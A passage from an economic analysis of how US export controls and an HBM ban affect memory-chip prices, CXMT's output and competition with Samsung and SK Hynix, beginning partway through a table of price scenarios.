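| Made ordinary DRAM on its 30,000 HBM wafers | 1.0% | $26 |
| Had a fifth more wafers | 2.4% | $24 |
| Had a fifth more wafers and matched its competitors' output per wafer | 9.7% | $17 |

The last row uses a deliberately generous assumption, that the controls caused all of CXMT's technical disadvantage. Even then, the chip would have cost about two and a half times as much as a year before without the controls. In the more realistic cases, the price would have been 5% to 11% lower. Less flexible demand would make all the effects larger, but the tool controls would still matter more to ordinary buyers than the HBM ban.

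The ban raises HBM prices in China and probably lowers them elsewhere. Samsung can sell the stacks it would have sold to Huawei to Nvidia or AMD instead, or use the capacity to make ordinary DRAM. American AI companies therefore benefit from the ban, although they still can't get all the memory they want. Epoch reports that Nvidia may give its Rubin Ultra accelerator as little as 192 GB of memory, after early reports of 1 TB, because HBM is so scarce and expensive.

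Chinese memory has not saved buyers much money either. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT charged only 5% to 10% less than its larger competitors. That could change when the boom ends. Nomura says CXMT is aiming for about 600,000 wafers a month in 2030 and YMTC for 500,000 in 2031, and state-backed factories may keep running at prices that would make a private company cut production. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told Chen that Chinese suppliers "do not need to flood overseas markets" to put pressure on prices. If they replace Korean memory inside China, Samsung and SK Hynix will have to sell that memory elsewhere.
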